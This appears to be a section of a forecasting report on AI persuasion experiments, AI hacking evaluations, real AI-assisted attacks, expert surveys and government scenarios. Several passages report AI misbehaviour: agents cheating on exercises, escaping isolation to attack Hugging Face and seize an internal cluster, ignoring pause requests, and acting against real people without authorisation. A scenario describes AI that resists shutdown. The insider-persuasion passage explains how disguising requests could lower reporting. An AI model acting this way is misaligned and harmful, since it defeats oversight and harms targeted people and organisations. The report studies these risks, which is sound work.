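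More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims made by a version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But they did not put people off either, and in the 2026 trials the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

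### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the 2025 experiments. In the 2026 trials, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

For mass persuasion, the size of the audience matters as much as the size of the effect. If a tenth of voters had one such conversation just before an election, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points, compared with about 0.2 points if they had it several months earlier. Either shift could matter in a very close vote, but anyone whose plan depends on lasting public support would have to keep reaching people.

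### From opinions to actions

A catastrophe usually requires people to do something, and a changed opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and arguing with facts worked worst of the eight strategies tested. The AI mainly got people who already sympathised with a cause to act on it.

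AI can also persuade people to give away small sums of money. In the 2026 trials against human experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence. Human canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, increased it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later.

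Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is very different from sabotaging one's employer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer to that case by testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for particular policies, investments or food supplements, while the control group read cards that were also one-sided. The model changed beliefs in all three areas, but changed what people did with their own bonus only in the investment task.

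When instructed to use tactics such as fear and guilt, the model used them in 30% of its replies about policy, compared with 9% when it had only a hidden goal, but it was no more successful on those topics. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so trials on British and American volunteers may not generalise to the rest of the world.

### Persuasion in everyday use

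All these trials paid people to have the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A survey experiment guarantees the first step, but outside one, traditional campaigns can still reach large numbers of voters much more easily than chatbots can.

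In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters using a general-purpose chatbot they built. First, 3,160 people used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

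The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a monthly payment of $1,500. Four in ten people in the secret group never saw an argument about basic income, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy.

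Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068, probably because a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained discussion. Users in the secret group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people per conversation but lose more users.

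Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also thinks AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results soon, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. But the eight-week trial may understate what a determined company could do. Its chatbot mentioned basic income at most once in a relevant session, and the researchers had not trained it to persuade. They had also told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. This may have made participants more resistant, since Orchinik and Rand report in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) that even a short general warning helps people resist.

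### Long relationships

People who talk with the same AI for months may come to trust it in ways that short trials can't measure. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week, without knowing that one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and ten of them (46%) installed a harmless app it recommended, compared with four (18%) for the human partner. The sample was small and the two partners recommended different apps, so the result is only suggestive.

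Some beliefs seem to change only after repeated use of an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month with a model designed to seek a relationship raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by 5 points, while a single session had no detectable effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people also deferred more to the AI over time, with their agreement rising from 23% to 28.5% over a month.

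In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, however, Claude became less persuasive over repeated questions, apparently because people noticed that it was unreliable. This result may differ because Claude misled people from the start of the quiz. People might be much less suspicious of an AI that gave good advice for a year and then lied once about something important, but no trial has tested this.

### Reaching one insider

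The average persuasive effect matters little in a scenario that needs a single insider, such as an employee with access to a power grid's controls, rather than millions of voters. The AI only has to find one unusually susceptible person. If one employee in 1,000 would comply, an AI that approached 3,000 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided nobody raised the alarm.

That proviso matters a great deal. Suppose each employee has a probability p of complying and a probability q of reporting the approach, and that one report ends the attempt. The chance that someone complies before anyone reports is then

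p / (p + q).

If one in 1,000 people would comply and one in 100 would report the request, the AI succeeds only 9% of the time, however many copies it runs. Better persuasion raises the share who comply, but an AI could gain as much by lowering the share who report it, for example by making the request look like routine work. Existing trials don't measure either share. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so experiments will probably never measure directly how many people an AI could talk into a catastrophic act.

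## Security tests and real attacks: cyber offence

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at hacking, partly because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, which gives an AI clear feedback as it practises. It mostly lacks such feedback when it tries to change people's minds. He also expected hacking to improve along with programming, because a model that understands code can search large programs for flaws more thoroughly than a person would. An operator with many copies could attack a large number of targets at once. The model could also practise privately on publicly available source code and become very good at hacking before it touched anyone else's computer.

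Steinhardt had little direct evidence for this in 2023. The only evidence he cited was that people had already used ChatGPT to write malware, including a kind that keeps changing its own code. He did not cite any hacking benchmark.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave his personal view that hacking would be among the first AI skills to matter to states, and would frighten people before AI-assisted bioterrorism did. His reasons were that models were improving especially fast at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory, and that the world has more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected governments to step in, which would hurt open models. He thought it would also hurt the campaign to pause AI, because no government would want to fall behind China's automated hackers. Events in 2026 fit the first part of this forecast. In June the Five Eyes,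 an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both cyberattack and defence within months.

### Isolated exercises and human time

The simplest tests of hacking are self-contained exercises. An evaluator sets up a program or machine with a known weakness, and the model has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. A computer can check the flag, so evaluators can run hundreds of these exercises.

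The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks by the skill they require. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the figure at 50% in 2025. By spring 2026, frontier models had solved all the basic tasks. The Decoder reports expert-level success rates of 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

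AISI also measures a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software. The length of each task is the time an expert needs to complete it, which was measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated by experts for the rest. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it was 16 minutes.

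According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model changed the result only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks over a similar period, which gives some support to Steinhardt's assumption that hacking ability improves with programming ability.

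The next models were far above this trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, a horizon of 16 minutes would have grown to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert between 8 and 12 hours. Six tasks are too few for a reliable measurement, and with so few failures AISI could not find the model's limit. AISI had also set a low limit on tokens. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

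Cheating makes some of these scores harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that all five models in another AISI study broke the rules of the exercises, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. An evaluator who doesn't notice that a model took a shortcut will overestimate how well it can do the intended task, although finding the shortcut may take some hacking skill.

An isolated exercise also leaves out much of a real attack. The evaluator has already chosen the target and made sure it has a weakness, and the model doesn't have to decide what to do after it gets in.

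### Simulated networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks with several machines and services, to test whether a model can combine many steps. The first two ranges had weak defences, and the model started with access to one part of the network. The third, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way through.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
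|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, weakly defended) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (stronger controls) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December, less than eight months after a model first completed the easiest of the three ranges. *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be high enough for almost any attacker.

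The low price matters for Steinhardt's argument about parallel attacks. If an attempt costs $50 and one in a hundred succeeds, each successful break-in costs $5,000 on average, and the attacker can make all the attempts at once. A spy who needs to get into one particular network can't spread attempts across many targets, so reliability matters more to the spy than to a criminal who will take any victim.

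AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results are therefore closer to what the developer, or a thief with a copy of the weights, could do with the models, and do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

Before Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, had judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. It expected skilled people to remain involved, with AI automating parts of the work. After Zero Energy, it titled its own assessment *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The result came from a simulation, so it doesn't refute a forecast about real attacks, but it removes much of the technical reason for that forecast.

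### Unknown flaws in real software

A harder test is to find a previously unknown flaw in software that people use. A model can't pass by remembering a published solution, because there isn't one. The finding is confirmed when the attack works or when the software's makers verify the flaw and repair it. These discoveries are hard to use for comparing models, because the makers repair each flaw once they know about it and the next model has to look for a different one.

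The number of software flaws being fixed suggests that AI has become very good at finding them. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports a speech by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with making this possible. We can't tell from these counts how many of the flaws an AI found, or how many an attacker could have used.

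### Attacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software designed for authorised security testing, which directs AI agents through an attack. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits what Steinhardt expected from running many copies of a model, but it is not evidence of superhuman skill.

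Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to data from the telecommunications company Verizon cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the figure covers all attackers, whether or not they used AI.

Attacks are hard to attribute to AI because an agent that exploits a well-known weakness can leave much the same traces as a person. The company that runs the model can see more. Anthropic could identify an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025 because the attackers were using its own model. It gave the campaign the highest possible risk score, although the number of techniques was unremarkable. The campaign was dangerous because the software around the model let the model carry out successive stages of an attack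 by itself. Nobody can observe open models this closely when attackers run them on their own machines.

At the beginning of November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. Both official statements can be true if the autumn attackers mostly used old weaknesses, in which case the flaws that frontier models discovered would have had little effect on crime so far.

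### The Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence about many copies acting together comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

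METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

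The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents acted without human direction throughout. They made contact on 8 July and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by the afternoon of 11 July. They used previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster before a security alert led to their discovery on 19 July.

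The incident shows that copies can divide up a long project without a human manager. One agent sent about a tenth of the work assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others were trying to use it within hours. METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

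It is less clear how much each additional agent contributed. A few agents made the important discoveries, and the rest often got in one another's way or ignored requests to pause. By 13 July the group had still not found a general way to fool the scoring system. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody has run the same attack with one agent or with 70, so forecasters can't use the incident to estimate how an attack's strength grows with the number of copies.

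Hundreds of the agents also worked for days under the false assumption that the scoring system would check their methods, and the group never corrected it. One would expect copies of the same model to share a mistake like this. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the main participant was an unreleased OpenAI model.

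A second case followed within weeks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own hacking tests. Some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. These agents had access to the open internet, so the case is weaker evidence than the OpenAI incident that agents can escape from isolation, but it makes that incident look less like a one-off.

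### How much of this is superhuman?

The evidence is strongest for speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra got through an entire defended network in an afternoon for about $50, which buys less than an hour of a professional security tester's time. Large numbers of agents can also keep up a tedious search for flaws, which no human team could match at the same price.

It is much harder to establish whether the best models are more skilled than the best human hackers. AISI defines the difficulty of its isolated exercises by how long an expert takes, so even a perfect score shows only that a model can match experts. Zero Energy and the Hugging Face break-in are stronger evidence of skill because nobody had prepared a solution. But no published test has given elite human hackers and a frontier model the same well-defended target and the same budget.

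The latest models may already be superhuman on networks like Zero Energy if "superhuman" means better than most professionals, which is roughly how Steinhardt used the word for mathematics. There is no evidence to show whether they are better than the strongest government teams.

How well AI agents can stay hidden matters for catastrophic risk and is especially uncertain. OpenAI's agents were so active in early July that they caused an outage in one of the company's internal services, and a team had noticed some of their messages as early as May. The agents went on for so long because the people responding to the outage did not realise what the messages meant. This is poor evidence that they could spend months inside a network whose owners were looking for them.

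The other is causing physical damage. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. But the range was weakly defended, and success in a simulation doesn't show that a model could make equipment fail at a real, well-defended power station. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, but does not forecast how much damage they would do.

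### Offence against defence

Defenders can use the same skill as attackers. A company can run a model on its own software and fix flaws before an attacker finds them, as Linux developers are rapidly doing. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so if fixes introduce few new ones, a long enough search should leave attackers with fewer to find. Defenders also have the source code and can search it before release.

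But after finding a flaw, a defender still has to install the repair on every affected computer, because an attacker needs only one that lacks it. The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), was therefore to connect fewer systems to the internet and install repairs within hours.

Defenders have a head start while developers control the best models. AISI found that the best open model of June 2026 matched closed models released four months earlier on isolated exercises and seven months earlier on cyber ranges. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap on ranges stays at about seven months, then by about mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can get through a network like Zero Energy. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open model.

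For now, ordinary precautions still work. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen in the autumn. However, those attackers used cheap models to exploit old vulnerabilities. Two models got through the Zero Energy test range in every completed run, even though it had stronger controls than AISI's earlier ranges. Defenders' head start in finding flaws with AI is also of little use to owners of old equipment whose manufacturers no longer issue patches.

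## Expert surveys and government scenarios

Forecasters can't run a security test or a persuasion trial on a model from 2030, so they have to extend today's results or ask people for their judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute asks hundreds of experts for numerical forecasts, while the British government and the OECD have written several detailed scenarios. The surveys and scenarios both produce capability profiles that cover abilities such as robotics, for which trends in coding and hacking are weak evidence.

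### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first three surveys. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry workers, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on each survey and gives written reasons for their answers.

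One question in the first survey described AI at the end of 2030 in three ways. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, later put the same three scenarios to economists, and summarise them roughly as follows:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
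| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The descriptions concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so a ban on driverless taxis would not make moderate progress count as slow. Because AI might advance quickly in mathematics and slowly in robotics, respondents had to consider which description would fit best overall.

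The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues contrast this with the heads of AI companies, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. There was little evidence that experts from industry sided with the company heads or that economists were more sceptical. When the institute compared its groups of experts across many questions, only 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

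Individual experts disagreed much more than the groups did. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the event happened about a year after the institute published these forecasts.

### What the 23% means

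The institute first reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, but it had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win the election.

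To see how far apart the two can be, let p be the probability that progress is rapid. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share that would choose "rapid" even if it isn't. Then

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If the panel always judged correctly, the expected share would equal the probability of rapid progress. But suppose a respondent thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and that 20% would see it even if it hadn't. An expected share of 23% then implies a probability of only 4%. If the respondent instead expects a cautious panel, in which 60% would recognise rapid progress and nobody would see it where there was none, the same answer implies 38%. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from the published average, because the survey did not ask how accurate they expected the panel to be.

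Some respondents probably also misread the question. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered as if it asked for a probability. The 23% may therefore be an average of answers to different questions.

The institute corrected its report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid description. It defended the question itself, arguing that nobody will be able to settle objectively in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but that it can count the panel's votes and reward the people who predicted them best. It also argued that asking about the panel separates a respondent's guess about everyone else from their own opinion, and that the report's main findings rest on many other questions.

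These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't make the answer a probability. The institute could have asked for both, which would have given it one figure to score in 2030 and another that readers could use now.

Critics also objected that even the slow description assumes a lot of progress, so people who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow". The institute replied that a description can be the best match without being accurate, and that more options would have made the survey longer. The 28% for slow progress therefore includes futures with much less capable AI than the slow description assumes, and the 23% for rapid progress includes futures that only partly resemble the rapid description.

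### Economists on capabilities and effects

Karger and colleagues, whose study is a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, did ask for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, their respondents estimated how likely each of the three descriptions was to be the best match in 2030, as judged by a panel of experts. The survey took about eight hours to complete. The table gives the average probabilities, followed by the median for rapid progress and the corresponding median when LEAP ran a shorter version in February 2026:

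| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Rapid, median | Rapid, median in LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts from industry and policy | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 19% | 20% |

The economists in LEAP gave rapid progress twice the probability that the other economists did. Karger and colleagues suggest that the two samples contained different kinds of people, and that LEAP's later date may have mattered. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, so who takes part could easily affect results like these.

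Respondents also forecast what would happen to the economy in each case. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s overall, and 3.5% if progress by 2030 was rapid. In the rapid case, the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Both changes are large, but the United States has seen growth that fast and labor force participation that low before.

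Separating the questions allowed Karger and colleagues to break down the variation in experts' forecasts of growth around 2050 by source. About 5% came from uncertainty about whether AI progress would be rapid. Another 26% came from disagreement between experts about growth at the same pace of AI progress, and the remaining 69% came from individual experts' own uncertainty about growth at a given pace.

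These experts disagree much less about P(C), the probability that the capable system will exist, than about what it would do if it existed. The 5% is small partly because few respondents thought rapid progress was likely and most expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth. Whether the system will exist would matter far more to someone who thinks it could kill a large part of humanity.

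### The update of June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey included a question from the first survey about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 means an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Another question was about METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

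| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact by 2040, first survey | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected impact by 2040, eighth survey | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The first two rows compare the same people's answers nine months apart, so a change in the panel's membership cannot explain the rise. Superforecasters raised their estimate about twice as much as experts did, and the public's estimate hardly changed.

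On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth that experts expected by December had already happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a worse underestimate. In late 2025, the median expert expected a score of 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, and a model reached that score soon after that survey closed.

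The eighth survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

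Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. Yet in February, the median expert on the same panel had also given a 20% chance to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These estimates seem inconsistent, because AGI by 2039 allows nine more years and doesn't require robots, so it should be more likely.

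The definitions explain part of the discrepancy. AI counts as AGI only if it meets the standard in every non-physical occupation, whereas the rapid description only has to fit better than the moderate one. The AGI answers are therefore another reason not to read the figures for rapid progress as the chance that AI will have all the abilities in that profile. A writer who relies on this panel for a scenario that requires all those abilities by 2030 should use a lower probability.

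### Harms under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked how much the pace of progress would change the risk of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The median expert's forecasts were:

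| | If progress by 2030 is slow | If progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts' main reason for the higher risk was that faster progress gives governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act before an event killed 10% of humanity.

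We can combine these forecasts with the probabilities that AI experts gave in the economists' survey. Assume that the risk by 2100 under moderate progress, m, lies somewhere between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid. The overall risk is then

0.38 × 2% + 0.46 × m + 0.16 × 10%,

which is between about 3% and 7%. Rapid progress contributes 1.6 percentage points, or between a quarter and a half of the total, although its probability is only 16%. The calculation mixes averages and medians from two different groups, so it is only a rough guide.

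The smallest figures are the least reliable. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. The comparison between slow and rapid progress may be more reliable than the figures in either column, since respondents gave both sets of estimates in the same format.

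For smaller disasters, the survey gave no scenario. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither requires the rapid profile, and the models that produced the hacking results of 2026 are still far from that profile in most other respects.

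If progress is rapid, the survey's median expert also sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The abilities that worried these respondents were surveillance and censorship, which a capability profile listing only programming, hacking and research would miss.

### The British government's five scenarios

Unlike a survey, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes its scenarios at length and gives no probabilities for them. The office, which advises the British government on science, wrote them with AISI and the technology ministry so that officials could test their plans against them. The scenarios therefore leave out anything the government might do in response.

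The office made its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts helped choose five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as the capability and safety of AI systems. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

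The office kept this method for the scenarios it published in June 2026, but it rewrote the evidence and every scenario. It now treats job loss and AI adoption as separate factors, because people may use AI widely without losing work to it. This raised the number of factors to six. The office also moved limits on chips and data into the capability factor. It added a scenario with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

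The five scenarios share three capability trajectories:

| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
| Cognitive tasks | Better than people at a minority | Equal to most people at most | Better than experts at virtually all |
| Programming and hacking | Better than experts | Far better than experts | Far better than experts |
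| Autonomy | Needs occasional human help | A month or more of work towards a goal that people set | Pursues goals over any length of time |
| AI research | Faster, but not fully automated | Largely automated, with diminishing returns | Automated, with rapid self-improvement |
| Robots | Repetitive work in factories | Some work in changing surroundings | Complex work in many industries |

Steinhardt's GPT2030 is superhuman at programming but is reset frequently, so it would fall between the first two columns. The systems in the last column resemble those that AI 2027 describes for the end of 2027, although the Government Office for Science places them in 2029.

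AI has almost exactly the same abilities in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, and they keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, open models are nearly as good as closed ones, and users can easily remove their safeguards. Criminals and states run automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which coordinate huge numbers of copies, gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down. The two futures differ because of who has access to the models and how well others can defend themselves, so forecasters could not tell from capabilities alone which one to expect.

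The set has no such pair for the highest trajectory. Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and its leading system secretly resists human control. Officials who work through all five scenarios therefore won't see one in which AI this capable does what its operators intend. This gap results from choosing five combinations out of many and isn't evidence that such a future is impossible.

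### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD published a similar exercise in February 2026, with four trajectories to 2030 in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD rates each one on its AI capability indicators, which score abilities such as language, problem solving and creativity on five-level scales. Readers can rate an existing system on the same scales to see which trajectory it is on, which is harder with the British narratives. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the OECD's trajectories to discuss what AI might be able to do by 2030.

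The OECD's scenarios explicitly include one in which AI progress stalls. In the lowest British trajectory, AI still becomes substantially more capable between 2026 and 2030, so anyone testing a plan against a future in which AI hardly improves needs the OECD's scenarios.

### Combining the two kinds

Attaching the surveys' probabilities to the governments' profiles calls for caution, even though LEAP's three descriptions seem to match the Government Office for Science's three trajectories. The office gives no probabilities of its own and states that estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of its work. It sees scenarios as a tool for situations in which even the range of outcomes is unknown.

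LEAP's slow description and the slowest British trajectory have matching labels but describe different abilities. In LEAP's slow description, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a day. In the slowest British trajectory, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms expert programmers, which is at least as good as LEAP's moderate description. The British trajectory is less advanced in robotics, where robots do only repetitive work in places such as factories, while in LEAP's slow description they unload dishwashers in some homes. The 28% that LEAP's experts gave to slow progress therefore can't be used as the probability of Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

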